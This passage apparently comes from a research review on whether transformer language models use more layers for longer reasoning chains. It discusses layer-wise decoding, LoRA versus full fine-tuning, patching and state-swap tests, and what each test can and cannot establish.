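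In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) controlled difficulty more tightly. They used short family stories in which the model must combine two to ten relations, such as "son" and "sister", into one word. After every layer, they decoded the last token's vector as if that layer were the final one. In some larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose several layers earlier on short chains of relations than on long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed the effect because they defined difficulty more loosely and averaged over many tokens.

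Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on stories that describe chains of relations. When they updated all the weights, the answer appeared in later layers for longer chains. When they used LoRA, which here trained only small corrections to the attention weights, the answer appeared at similar depths for short and long chains. Only the LoRA models stayed accurate on chains of 11 to 15 relations, so using more layers for longer chains didn't go with better generalisation. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully tuned models had already used all their layers on chains of the training lengths.

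These results show that depth use can grow with chain length, but not how fast it grows. Combining relations one by one takes four steps for five relations and nine for ten, while combining them in pairs takes three rounds for five and four for ten. If each step or round took a similar number of layers, the extra delay between five and ten relations would distinguish the two methods. Family stories complicate the measurement because longer ones contain more siblings, and adding a sibling to the chain usually doesn't change the answer.

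Their main patching experiment has a similar problem. It starts with stories that contain only brothers and sisters and changes one relation, making the answer "uncle" or "aunt". A model can answer correctly by detecting a non-sibling relation anywhere in the chain and using the last person's gender. The experiment shows when information about a relation reaches the last token, but not that the model composes the relations in order. Curth and colleagues repeated it on more varied stories. Information still left the changed word earlier in longer stories, but it no longer arrived earlier at the last token.

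The choice of metric can also change the conclusion. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from several families of models and found that shallow layers mattered most for retrieval and middle to deep layers for reasoning. The depth a model used varied with the task, the model and the metric.

### Which verdicts the tests can support

In a pretrained model, the tests can more easily rule out a specific algorithm at a specific place than identify the algorithm the model uses.

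| Test | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against number of steps | The model combines at least that many facts or operations, if the test excludes shortcuts | Linear or exponential growth with depth |
| Probes for intermediate states | The model doesn't complete one step per layer at the probed positions | A choice between parallel methods, or the absence of a chain elsewhere |
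| Patching one changed word | Where and at what depth the model still needs information about that word | The operation that combines it with the rest |
| Swapping an intermediate result | Later layers use the stored result | One step per layer, unless the swap works at every step |

Swapping an intermediate result is the closest equivalent of the state-swap test. For the Tesla question, the experimenter could run a question about someone who died at 79, take the vector at the end of the phrase about the death, and copy it into the original run. If the model uses the stored age, the answer should change from radon to gold, element 79. The experimenter should repeat the swap with a prompt that supplies 79 in a different way, such as the answer to a sum. If only the first swap changes the answer, the vector may identify the person rather than encode the number. Repeating the swap at each layer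 would show how late the model can still use a new intermediate result.

The box study lacks a positive control for its negative result. Sesodia and colleagues trained a 32-layer transformer to advance step by step, using additional losses at intermediate layers. Fine-tuning CodeLlama-13B in the same way on the box task, with a loss for each earlier state of the queried box, might produce a model that works through the operations in order. If Tang and colleagues' probes then found earlier states in earlier layers of the fine-tuned model, their failure to find them in the original model would be much stronger evidence against sequential tracking.
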